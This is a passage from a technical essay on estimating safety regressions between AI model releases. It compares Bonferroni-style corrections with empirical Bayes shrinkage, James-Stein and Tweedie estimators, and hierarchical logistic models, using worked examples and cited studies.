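A correction determines whether category A is flagged but leaves its estimate at 7 points, so the winner's curse remains. A reader who learns that the result "survived correction for multiple comparisons" may even trust the unadjusted number more.

For any given true effect, a stricter significance threshold also increases the average exaggeration among results that pass it, as van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. They name corrections for multiple comparisons as one cause of this exaggeration, since these lower each test's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect.

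*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures the winner's curse with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. With 80% power the ratio is a harmless 1.12, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50%.

Suppose that a category has a true difference of 4 points and a standard error of 2. Leaving aside the very rare flags in the wrong direction, the average flagged difference is

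true difference + standard error × (height of the bell curve at a) / (area beyond a)

where a is the distance from the true difference up to the threshold, in standard errors. Under Bonferroni the threshold is 5.73 points, so a is 0.865, the height is 0.274 and the area is 0.194. The average flagged difference is 4 + 2 × 1.42, or 6.8 points, and the exaggeration ratio is 1.7. Without the correction, the ratio would be 1.4. The table adds a smaller and a larger true difference.

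| True difference (points) | Chance of a flag, uncorrected | Exaggeration ratio, uncorrected | Chance of a flag, Bonferroni | Exaggeration ratio, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 2.5 | 3% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.4 | 19% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 85% | 1.1 | 55% | 1.2 |

The correction therefore misses four out of five true regressions of 4 points, and it overstates the ones it finds by more than the uncorrected threshold does. It doesn't make the estimate for A any worse, because A's observed difference is 7 points under every rule and passes both thresholds. The exaggeration builds up over many tables, in the record of regressions that developers thought were worth reporting.

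Defenders of error control can reply that a threshold is only meant to test whether a regression exists, which is enough to decide whether to investigate. For the regression's size, they can point to the simultaneous interval, which remains valid after selection and shows that the true difference in A could be as small as 1.3 points. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* also criticizes the exaggeration ratio itself, and prefers estimates adjusted for bias or the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. A system card could easily print the critical effect size. A reader who sees "7 points, threshold 5.7" can tell that even a modest true regression would have been flagged only if the observed difference was at least 5.7 points.

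A drawback of the ratio is that it requires a realistic guess at the true effect from outside the data. Gelman and Carlin show why the guess matters with a study that found the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Safety teams could base their guess on differences between earlier releases.

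The defence works for deciding whether to investigate, but a developer also has to decide which regressions deserve the most work, and an interval from 1.3 to 12.7 points helps little with that. The other rows of the table show how large these differences tend to be, but error control uses those rows only to set the threshold. Van Zwet and Cator conclude that the estimates must be shrunk to reduce the bias.

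## Shrinking the differences with empirical Bayes

A developer with limited time for safety work needs to know how large each regression is, and all the rows together give information about this that no single row does. In the constructed example, noise alone would give the observed differences a variance of about 4, the square of the 2-point standard error. Their actual variance is 8, so roughly half of the variation is noise, and the measured differences are probably more spread out than the true ones.

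Shrinkage removes this excess spread by moving every difference towards the mean. Someone dividing up the work needs an estimate for every category, which shrinkage gives, rather than a short list of flags. Shrinkage also avoids Rothman's objection to adjustment. A category with very many prompts stays very close to its measured value.

### The normal model

The standard version assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve across categories, with mean m and variance tau². This curve is called the prior, and tau² is the between-category variance. The standard version also assumes that each observed difference d is the true difference plus bell-shaped noise with variance s².

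For any one category, the analyst then has two guesses at the true difference. One is m, which is typically off by tau, and the other is d, which is typically off by s. The best combination weights each guess by one over its variance:

estimate = (m / tau² + d / s²) / (1 / tau² + 1 / s²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by tau² × s² and rearranging gives the usual form:

estimate = m + [tau² / (tau² + s²)] × (d − m)

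The fraction in brackets is the share of the variance in observed differences that comes from true differences. If noise is negligible, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate stays near d. If the true difference barely varies across categories, the fraction is close to 0 and every estimate ends up near m.

A fully Bayesian analyst would choose m and tau² from outside knowledge. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates them from the table. The mean of the twelve differences gives m = 1. Because the noise is independent of the true differences, their variances add, so the observed variance of 8 is an estimate of tau² + s². Subtracting s² = 4 leaves tau² = 4. (If the observed variance were below 4, the analyst would set tau² to zero and estimate 1 point for every category.)

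The fraction is therefore 4/8, so each difference moves halfway to the mean. The remaining variance in each category is tau² × s² / (tau² + s²) = 2, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √2, or 2.8 points, on either side of the shrunken difference.

| Category | Observed difference (points) | Shrunk estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 | -0.3 to 5.3 |
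| C | 3 | 2.0 | -0.8 to 4.8 |
| D, E, F | 2 | 1.5 | -1.3 to 4.3 |
| G | 0 | 0.5 | -2.3 to 3.3 |
| H, I | -1 | 0.0 | -2.8 to 2.8 |
| J, K, L | -2 | -0.5 | -3.3 to 2.3 |

These intervals are 29% narrower than the ordinary ones because each estimate also uses data from the other eleven rows. The analyst can use them to compare priorities. Under the model, there is a 92% chance that the regression in A exceeds 2 points, compared with 64% for B, and a 77% chance that A's true regression is larger than B's.

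The model also gives B a 96% chance of being a true regression, although B's Holm-adjusted p-value was 0.50. The results differ because Holm's procedure limits the chance of flagging a category whose true difference is zero, whereas the normal model assumes that exact zeros don't occur and that the average category got worse by 1 point. That average has a standard error of about 0.8, so the table doesn't rule out an average change of zero. Someone who doubts the 1-point average could shrink towards zero instead, which would make category A's estimate 3.6 points.

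Adding categories affects a shrunken estimate less than it affects a corrected threshold. If the table had twelve more rows with the same differences, A's estimate would fall only from 4.0 to 3.9 points. But adding categories in which nothing changed can still make a regression look smaller. Twelve such categories would lower both the mean and the between-category variance, and A's estimate would fall to about 2.8 points.

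### Unequal standard errors

In real tables, some categories have many more prompts than others, so the formula uses each category's own s. Suppose m and tau² stay the same but A's 7 points came from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is 4. The fraction becomes 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the estimate is 2.2 points. With 800 prompts, the standard error would be 1, the fraction 0.8 and the estimate 5.8 points.

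With 50 prompts, A would rank below B, whose 4 points from 200 prompts shrink to 2.5. Such reversals can't happen when all the standard errors are equal. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives a real example from a survey of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first city's excess to 3.5% and the second's to 19%.

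Estimating tau² takes more work in this case because each category's squared distance from the mean overestimates tau² by that category's own s², on average. The analyst subtracts each category's s² from its squared distance and averages the results, giving more weight to categories with smaller s². The weights depend on tau², so a computer repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing.

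Results near 100% also cause a problem here. When neither model fails on any prompt in a category, the standard error is zero and the fraction is exactly 1. The difference is then not shrunk at all, even though such a category gives the least information about rare failures. Transforming the rates before shrinking them reduces this problem, and modeling the individual responses avoids it.

### The James-Stein estimator

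In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage improves on the raw measurements even without a prior. The version that shrinks towards the mean of the table is

estimate = m + [1 − (k − 3) × s² / S] × (d − m)

where k is the number of categories and S is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, which is 88 in the example. The factor is 1 − 9 × 4 / 88, or 0.59, so A's estimate is 4.5 points and B's is 2.8.

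Subtracting variances, as above, gives the same formula with k − 1 in place of k − 3. The James-Stein version shrinks less to correct a bias that comes from dividing by S. Even if S is right on average, 1/S is too high on average, because an unusually small S raises 1/S by more than an unusually large S lowers it. If the noise and the prior are both normal, replacing k − 1 with k − 3 (here, 11 with 9) corrects this bias exactly.

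The theorem concerns the total squared error, the sum over all categories of the squared distance between the estimate and the true difference. With four or more categories, the expected total is lower for the James-Stein estimates than for the raw differences, whatever the true differences are. The proof requires independent, bell-shaped noise with the same known standard error in every category. It assumes nothing about how the true differences arose, so the result holds even if categories such as fraud and self-harm have nothing in common.

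The reduction in average squared error depends on the spread of the true differences. With twelve categories and a standard error of 2 points, the error falls by about 60% if tau is 1 point, by 38% if it is 2 points and by only 3% if it is 10 points. In the last case, the raw differences are far apart compared with the noise, so the estimator barely shrinks them.

The guarantee of lower total error doesn't extend to single categories. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for one of k components can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw measurement, which is about three times for a table of twelve. This can happen to a category whose true difference is far from all the others. In a safety table, that could be the category with the worst regression, and a lower total error would hardly make up for underestimating it.

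Twelve is also a small number of categories for estimating a prior. Efron wrote in 2019 that empirical Bayes methods need large numbers of parallel problems to be effective. In the example, a 95% interval for tau² + s² runs from 4 to 23, so tau² could be from about 0 to 19. Category A's estimate would be 1 point at the lower end of tau²'s range and 6 points at the upper end. The half-point gap between A's two estimates, 4.0 and 4.5, is small by comparison. The intervals in the table above don't include this uncertainty, because they treat the estimates of m and tau² as exact.

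### Why shrinkage counters selection

Suppose a developer produces many tables of twelve categories, and the true differences follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 4. With a standard error of 2 points, the observed differences have a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.83. The largest of the twelve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1 + 1.63 × 2.83 = 5.6 points. The true difference in that category averages 3.3 points, so the winner's curse is 2.3 points. Shrinking the largest difference halfway to the mean brings its average down to 3.3 points, which removes the bias.

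The correction works even though the formula doesn't use the fact that category A had the largest observed difference. The shrunk estimate is the average true difference among all categories with the same observed difference. Most categories with an observed difference of 7 points reached it partly by luck, because true differences near 4 are much more common than true differences near 7. The average true difference among them is 4. The differences in the other eleven categories are independent of A's, so knowing that they were all smaller adds no information about A. The estimate is therefore the same whether A was the largest of twelve or the only category that the developer tested.

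This argument assumes that the analyst knows the prior. An analyst who must estimate m and tau² from each table does slightly worse. Over many tables, the estimate for the top category averages about 3.2 points with the variance-subtraction method and about 3.6 with James-Stein, against a true average of 3.3. Both are much closer to the truth than the raw average of 5.6, as long as the true differences follow a bell curve. Statisticians disagree about how well shrinkage protects against the winner's curse when they don't.

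### Tweedie's formula

One method dispenses with the bell-shaped prior. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron studies an equation that Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956:

estimate = d + s² × (slope of log p at d)

Here p is the density of the observed differences, the smooth curve that their histogram would approach as more of them were collected. The formula requires bell-shaped noise, but the prior can have any shape and does not appear in the equation.

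The slope shows which way noise has probably pushed a category's observed difference. If the curve falls steeply around 7 points, far more categories have values just below 7 than just above it. A category observed at 7 is then more likely to have a true difference below 7 that noise raised than one above 7 that noise lowered, so the negative slope pulls its estimate down. In the example, a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 8 has a log slope of −(d − 1) / 8. At 7 points this is −0.75, and the estimate is 7 − 4 × 0.75, or 4.0, as before.

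The results change when the prior has a different shape. Suppose that nine in ten categories are truly unchanged, and that the true differences in the remaining tenth follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. The density of observed differences then has a narrow peak and long tails. An observed difference of 3 points lies on the steep side of the peak and shrinks to 0.2, while one of 7 points lies in the flat tail and shrinks only to 5.7. A normal model with the same overall variance would shrink them to 1.4 and 3.3. It would overstate the difference in a category that is probably unchanged and understate it in one that probably got worse.

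This second pattern is plausible for safety tables, since a change in training may affect only a few areas, but telling the two patterns apart requires a lot of data. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists apply Tweedie's formula to the measured effects of DNA variants across the whole genome. They divide the range of effects into bins of equal width, count the variants in each bin and fit a smooth curve to the counts. A histogram of twelve safety categories has a single point in its right tail, so no curve fitted to it would have a reliable slope there. The normal model needs only a mean and a variance from the table, so it is the practical choice for short tables. An automated audit with 60 measures comes closer to providing enough data for Tweedie's formula, though correlated measures provide less information than 60 independent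 ones.

### Batting averages

In the best-known demonstration of shrinkage, Efron and Morris used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The later averages came from about 370 attempts per player, so they were a good approximation of the truth. A developer who tests 45 prompts per category and wants to predict the results on 370 more is in a similar situation.

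They transformed the averages so that the noise in each had a variance of about 1. The spread between players was only slightly larger than this noise would produce, so the James-Stein formula moved each player 79% of the way to the overall mean. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones. The shrunk average was the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

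Efron and Morris deliberately included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, who led the table with an average of .400. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the raw figure was too high, as the winner's curse predicts. But the shrunk estimate, .290, was too low by a slightly larger margin. Anyone who knew Clemente's record from earlier seasons would have expected it to be too low.

Their remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move from its measurement. With a limit of about 0.7 standard errors, Clemente's estimate became .351, and the total squared error for all 18 players rose from 5.0 to 5.8. In theory, this limit cuts the worst expected error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.5 times, and it keeps 80% of the error reduction from shrinkage. A safety team could similarly limit each estimate's movement to one standard error, or 2 points. Category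 A's estimate would then be 5.0 points instead of 4.0. The other eleven categories would keep their shrunk values, since none moves by more than 1.5 points.

One example doesn't show that shrinkage usually helps this much. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey said that it would reduce the error by no more than ten percent in practical situations. Efron and Morris responded with three cases in which the error fell by half or more, but they chose cases where they expected the method to work. They write that they left out no negative results, but that applying the method blindly would gain little in most cases.

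### A test on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed to be the first extensive test of empirical Bayes on language-model benchmarks. They used four small models and more than a dozen question sets, each with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups, such as topics or tasks. They aimed to estimate a model's accuracy in each subgroup from a small sample.

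The design resembles that of the baseball study. Fogliato and colleagues drew a sample from each question set, with as few as 10 questions in the smallest subgroups. They estimated each subgroup's accuracy in three ways: directly, with the plain average; with a regression that predicted it from results on other subgroups; and with an empirical Bayes combination of the two. They compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full question set and repeated the process 1,000 times.

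Their formula is the same as the normal model's, except that each subgroup shrinks towards its own regression prediction instead of a common mean. The regression could use the content of the questions, the AI model's identity and its confidence in its answers. In practice, the regression's predictions differed between AI models but were similar across topics for the same AI model, so the result was close to shrinking towards each AI model's average.

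On multiple-choice questions, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error on average 30% lower than the direct averages and 20% lower than the regression. The benefit shrank with more data per subgroup. When all subgroups had the same number of questions, the typical reduction compared with direct averages was 19% with 10 questions per subgroup, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50.

Shrinkage did not always reduce error. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large and varied benchmark, the regression predicted badly and most subgroups were large enough for direct averages to be precise. The empirical Bayes estimates had 60% more error than the direct averages there, though both errors were small. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the empirical Bayes estimates had less than half the error of the direct averages.

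The 95% intervals were on average 20% narrower than the direct ones. In most cases they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, somewhat below the intended 95%. Fogliato and colleagues used a method that remains valid when the true values don't follow a bell curve, but like the false coverage rate, its guarantee holds only on average, in this case over all subgroups. They also warn against minimising the average error over all subgroups when only some of them are of interest. This warning applies to a developer who writes about the three worst categories.

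Fogliato and colleagues also tested empirical Bayes on ordinary tabular data. Their results on two datasets with fewer than ten subgroups are relevant to a table with twelve rows. On both datasets, empirical Bayes had a lower error than the direct averages, but the regression alone did better still. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that having so few subgroups led to poor estimates of the regression and the between-group variance.

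The larger gap is that the study estimated the accuracy of one model at a time. One of its question sets, ToxiGen, is about detecting hate speech, but the study didn't estimate differences in harmful responses between an old model and a new one. A model's accuracy can vary enormously between topics, but the difference between two successive models probably varies less, because they usually have similar strengths, which cancel in the subtraction. Noise would then make up a larger share of the spread in differences. That would increase the potential gain from shrinkage, but it would also make tau² harder to estimate, because the analyst has to find a small variance by subtracting one noisy number from another.

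### Evidence on differences

No published study seems to have tested shrinkage on safety differences between two models. Mandujano Reyes's recent framework for comparing language models uses similar mathematics. It models the effects of questions and subject areas as draws from common distributions, but it treats each model's effect as fixed, so it does not shrink the differences between models.

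The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers study whether a treatment works better in some groups of patients than in others. Each subgroup's treatment effect is a difference between two arms of a trial, much as a safety difference is between two models. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials with 25 subgroups, and every shrinkage model had lower overall error than the separate subgroup estimates in every scenario.

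The same simulations tested the extreme alternative of using the trial's overall effect for every subgroup. This had lower overall error than the separate estimates except where the subgroups differed most. But when the true effects differed, its 95% intervals for the worst-covered subgroup contained the true effect only 2% to 39% of the time, depending on the scenario. Shrinkage had less bias and better coverage than using the overall effect. The separate estimates had the most accurate coverage but larger errors. Their coverage is a reason to print the raw differences and their intervals beside the shrunk ones in a safety table.

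Technology companies face a similar problem when they test changes to a website or app and launch the ones that seem to work best. Meta's *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier work, estimates using priors based on past experiments outperformed face-value estimates in specific settings. It also warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all after the best-looking results have been selected. It proposes giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that a poor prior does less damage to any one estimate.

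A recent failure in AI forecasting suggests another condition for shrinkage to work. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied James-Stein shrinkage to a language model's probability forecasts for clusters of related questions, and estimated the noise from ten repeated forecasts per question. The method failed as a baseline, and neither allowing for unequal variances nor using a log-odds scale helped. One plausible reason is that repeated forecasts measure only how much a model's answers vary, not how far they are wrong on average. Related questions can also have very different true probabilities, so their common mean may be a poor target.

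The first problem could also arise in a safety table. If a judge model consistently marks the new model's cautious answers about drugs as harmful, the observed difference on illegal substances will be too high in every repetition of the test. The standard error doesn't include this bias, so the formula would count it as true variation between categories and shrink too little.

Developers could test shrinkage on safety differences with data they already have. For a release with thousands of prompts per category, they could draw 50 or 200 prompts from each, compute raw and shrunk differences, and compare both with the difference on the remaining prompts. Repeating this for several past releases would show how large the errors are for the category that comes out worst, which an average over all categories can hide.

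## Hierarchical models of the individual responses

The normal shrinkage formula needs only a difference and a standard error for each category, but it relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when almost every response is harmless. Some statisticians therefore fit one hierarchical model to all the graded responses instead of summarizing each category first. Such a model handles the counts without the normal approximation and accounts for both AI models having answered the same prompts. It can also distinguish ten answers to one prompt from one answer to each of ten prompts.

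### The logistic model

The usual choice is a logistic model, which works with odds instead of rates. The odds of a harmful response are the chance that it is harmful divided by the chance that it is not, so a rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so no estimate can imply a rate below 0% or above 100%. For one response to one prompt, the model is

log odds of harm = a + category + prompt + (b + d) × new

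Here "new" is 1 for the new model's responses and 0 for the old model's, and a is the overall level. The category and prompt terms are high for categories and prompts that tend to draw harmful responses from both models. The term b is the average change from the old model to the new one, and d is how much one category's change differs from that average. The analyst assumes that the category terms, the prompt terms and the values of d each follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Software estimates the variances of these distributions along with the other parameters.

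The difference between the models in a category is b + d, where b is the average change. The variance of d is the between-category variance tau², now measured in log odds. The smaller it is, the more each category's estimated difference shrinks toward b. The variance of the category terms does not determine this shrinkage, because fraud prompts can be far riskier than self-harm prompts for both models even if the change between the models is the same in both categories.

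The prompt term accounts for the pairing of the two models' responses by prompt. If the old model's odds of a harmful response to a prompt are O, the new model's odds are O × R, where the odds ratio R is e to the power b + d. The chance that only the new model fails, divided by the chance that only the old one fails, is also R, because O cancels. So when exactly one model fails on a prompt, the probability that it is the new one is R / (1 + R), however hard the prompt is.

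If the developer runs each prompt several times, the hierarchical model needs another term to account for prompts that affect the new AI model differently from the old one. Without it, 20 prompts run ten times each would count as nearly 200 separate pieces of evidence about the category.

In the constructed example, modeling the individual responses gives about the same estimates as the table. Suppose that the verdicts differ on exactly 16 prompts in each category, split 15 to 1 in category A and 12 to 4 in B. An approximate fit to all twelve categories gives an average odds ratio of about 1.3 and a tau of about 0.5. The estimates are about 4 points for A and 2.5 for B. The two approaches give different estimates when harmful responses are rare.

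### Three harmful responses against none

Suppose the old model gives no harmful responses to a category's 200 prompts and the new model gives 3. The raw difference is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.86 points and a 95% interval from -0.2 to 3.2. But the models differ on only three prompts, and if they were equally safe, all three harmful responses would come from the same model a quarter of the time.

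If this category were a thirteenth row in the constructed example, the normal formula would hardly change its estimate, because the small standard error makes the row look precisely measured. With a mean of 1 point and a tau² of 4, the result would be 1.4 points.

In the logistic model, the chance that all three failures belong to the new model is [R / (1 + R)]³. This is 13% if R is 1, 42% if R is 3, 75% if R is 10 and 97% if R is 100. The chance keeps rising as R grows, so the best-fitting R is infinite. The three failures are evidence against a large improvement, but they put no upper limit on the regression, so that limit has to come from the prior.

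The next table shows how much the prior matters if the average category did not change and the two models' rates still add up to the observed 1.5%. The second column gives the range of odds ratios that covers 95% of categories under each prior.

| Tau (log odds) | Prior range of odds ratios | Estimated odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of a regression | Estimated difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
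| 0.5 | 0.4 to 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 76% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 13 | 88% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 50 | 7 | 0.7 to 140 | 95% | 1.0 |

Every prior pulls the difference below the raw 1.5 points, but the largest estimate is five times the smallest. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, the first row would give 0.9 points and the last 1.4, so the choice of prior would still matter, though much less.

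An analyst would normally estimate tau from the other categories rather than pick it by hand. With the average change and tau from the constructed example, the thirteenth category's estimate is 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 from the normal formula. The estimates differ because the normal formula assumes that changes in percentage points are similar across categories, so a change of a point or two is ordinary even where harm is rare. The logistic model assumes that relative changes in the odds are similar. A rise from 1% to 2% then counts the same as one from 50% to 67%, and if the old model almost never failed in a category, the new one will probably rarely fail there too.

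The logistic assumption is usually more plausible, but it is badly wrong when a change in training breaks a safeguard in a single area, which is the kind of regression a safety team most wants to catch. Three harmful responses in a category that previously had none are a good reason to run more prompts, whatever the shrunken estimate is.

### The argument that corrections become unnecessary

In *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) make the best-known case for replacing corrections with a hierarchical model. Like Rothman, they doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms in the usual sense than about getting an effect's direction wrong or its size badly wrong. They attribute these errors to analysing each comparison separately, and their remedy is to put all the comparisons into one model.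 A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates, whereas a hierarchical model moves the estimates towards each other.

This makes confident claims rarer, because shrinkage reduces the gap between two categories by more than it reduces the uncertainty about the gap. If z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then

z after shrinkage = z before × √[tau² / (tau² + s²)]

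In the constructed example, the observed gap between A and B is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, so z is 1.06. Shrinkage multiplies z by √0.5, giving 0.75, which corresponds to the 77% chance found earlier that A's true regression is larger than B's. As the true differences vary more relative to the noise, the multiplier rises from near zero, where confident claims nearly disappear, to near 1, where the model makes almost no correction.

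One of their examples concerns coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight high schools. The estimated effects ranged from -3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The hierarchical estimates ranged from 5 to 11, and the top school's estimate fell from 28 to 11.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 repetitions of this study, with true effects that had a standard deviation of 5 points. In each repetition, they compared all 28 pairs of schools. They repeated the simulation with a standard deviation of 10 points.

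| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Of these, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

In the first simulation, the separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of repetitions, while the hierarchical model did so in 5%, although it was not set up to limit that rate.

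The same table also shows a loss of power. With the larger effects, the separate estimates correctly identified a difference in about 10% of comparisons, and the hierarchical model did so in about 3%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method doesn't reduce power as traditional corrections do. The claim holds better in the paper's example of average mathematics scores in the US states, which differ so much that the hierarchical model gave more confident conclusions than a false-discovery-rate correction. A safety table in which half the variation is noise is more like the schools example than the states example.

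The 5% figure is also not guaranteed. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) simulated 2,016 kinds of dataset in which some group means were exactly equal. The hierarchical model's family-wise error rate was never higher than that of separate estimates, but it exceeded 5% in about 73% of the scenarios. The rate was highest when shrinkage was weak, when there were many groups, and when some groups had much less data than others. The paper measures shrinkage on a scale from 0 to 1 and suggests that values above about 0.65 make a separate correction unnecessary. The constructed example, where each difference moves halfway to the mean, has a shrinkage of about 0.5.

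Gelman can answer that exact equality doesn't occur, so the family-wise error rate is the wrong target. The requirement that the model be correct is harder to meet. Despite its title, Gelman's blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) assumes that the prior and the data model are correct. The model must also include every comparison. Gelman (2017) recommends analysing them all together rather than choosing "one or two or three out of context". A developer who fits a hierarchical model only to the categories that looked interesting leaves out data needed to estimate the size of a typical change.

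### Use in AI evaluation

AI evaluations have used hierarchical models mostly to estimate how well each AI model performs. None of the work described below includes a term for how the difference between two AI models varies by category, which is d in the logistic model above.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a software package for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it by comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Conventional t-tests had found GPT-4o better on two of the four, DS-1000 and BoolQ. The hierarchical model gave the same results, and on DS-1000 its 95% intervals for accuracy were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

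In this comparison, each benchmark score shrinks towards the same AI model's average for coding or reasoning, and that average shrinks towards the model's overall level. The differences between the models shrink only as a by-product. The amount of shrinkage depends on how much accuracy varies between benchmarks, not on how much the gap between the models varies. If one benchmark is much harder than another for both models, the software estimates a large variance and shrinks the scores little, even if the gap is the same on every benchmark. The comparison also has no term for individual questions, so it does not use the fact that both models answered the same ones.

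Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. The two-model comparison can't test this, because its smallest benchmark has 257 questions. Their low-data example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task. Most tasks were either always or never solved, and a statistical model that allowed for this pattern fitted better than one that didn't. But the dataset has 11,650 observations, and a better fit does not establish that estimates from a small sample would match those from a large one. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which compared small-sample estimates with full results, is stronger evidence for shrinkage with little data.

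One of the package's decision rules treats two AI models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be risky in a safety table. A model tested on very few prompts has a wide interval, which can easily contain a safe model's narrow one, so the rule can class it as equivalent to the safe model just because there is little data on it.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The true difference in a safety category is a difference in generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs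 of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who treats the test prompts as the whole population could therefore report a regression that a test on new prompts would not confirm.

NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its hierarchical models (also called mixed models) gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, but questions varied more in difficulty on the first, and answers to the same question were less consistent on the second. Writing more prompts would therefore help more with the first task, and running each prompt more often would help more with the second. These results cover each language model's average accuracy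 and each question's difficulty, but not shrunken differences by category.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, extend a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn. They ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly through GPT-4o mini and estimated how often it refused each one. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. Yet there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, which an average over the 100 prompts would not show. An attacker who repeated such a prompt would nearly always succeed.

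This method gives each prompt its own independent prior, so the responses to one prompt do not affect the estimate for another, and the estimates do not shrink towards a common mean. If r of n responses are harmful, a flat prior gives an estimate of (r + 1) / (n + 2). Applied to whole categories, this would turn 0 and 3 harmful responses in 200 into rates of 0.5% and 2.0%, which still differ by about 1.5 percentage points. A Bayesian analysis does not reduce the winner's curse unless its prior links the categories. Kher and colleagues leave a hierarchical version to future work.

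The UK institute has also used hierarchical models to decide when a test has run long enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops testing an AI model on a task once the 97% interval for its score is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. In nine trials, each planned with about 200 items and ten runs per item, this cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. The method shrinks the estimates for items towards each other, but it analyses each combination of model and task separately, so it doesn't shrink differences between models either.

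As a safeguard for rare events, Pilditch requires the interval to be five times narrower before testing stops when the measured rate is below 1%. There is no such safeguard near 100%, so whether a safety test gets this extra caution depends on how the developer scores responses. If 99.5% of responses are harmless, counting the harmful ones would trigger the safeguard, but counting the harmless ones, as Anthropic's tables do, would not.

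Some evaluators who use mixed models still correct for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose tests include SafetyBench, fits logistic models with a term for each prompt and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its main results. This is consistent with Gelman's argument, because the models shrink the prompt terms but not the effects that the study tests, and so don't account for testing several of them.

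### What these models cost

The first drawback is that the choice of prior can decide the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an example in which model B is truly better than model A on one of three tasks. B answers 115 of 200 questions correctly on that task and A answers 100, while they tie on two much larger tasks. A standard interval for the average difference includes zero. With a strong prior, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour, which the paper presents as the correct conclusion.

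But the prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task, and it already assumed accuracies of about 52.5% for B and 50% for A. If both models had the same prior, centred on 50%, the estimated advantage would be about 0.1 points and the interval would include zero. A developer comparing its own models should use a prior that treats the old and new models alike, and should also publish the results under at least one other prior.

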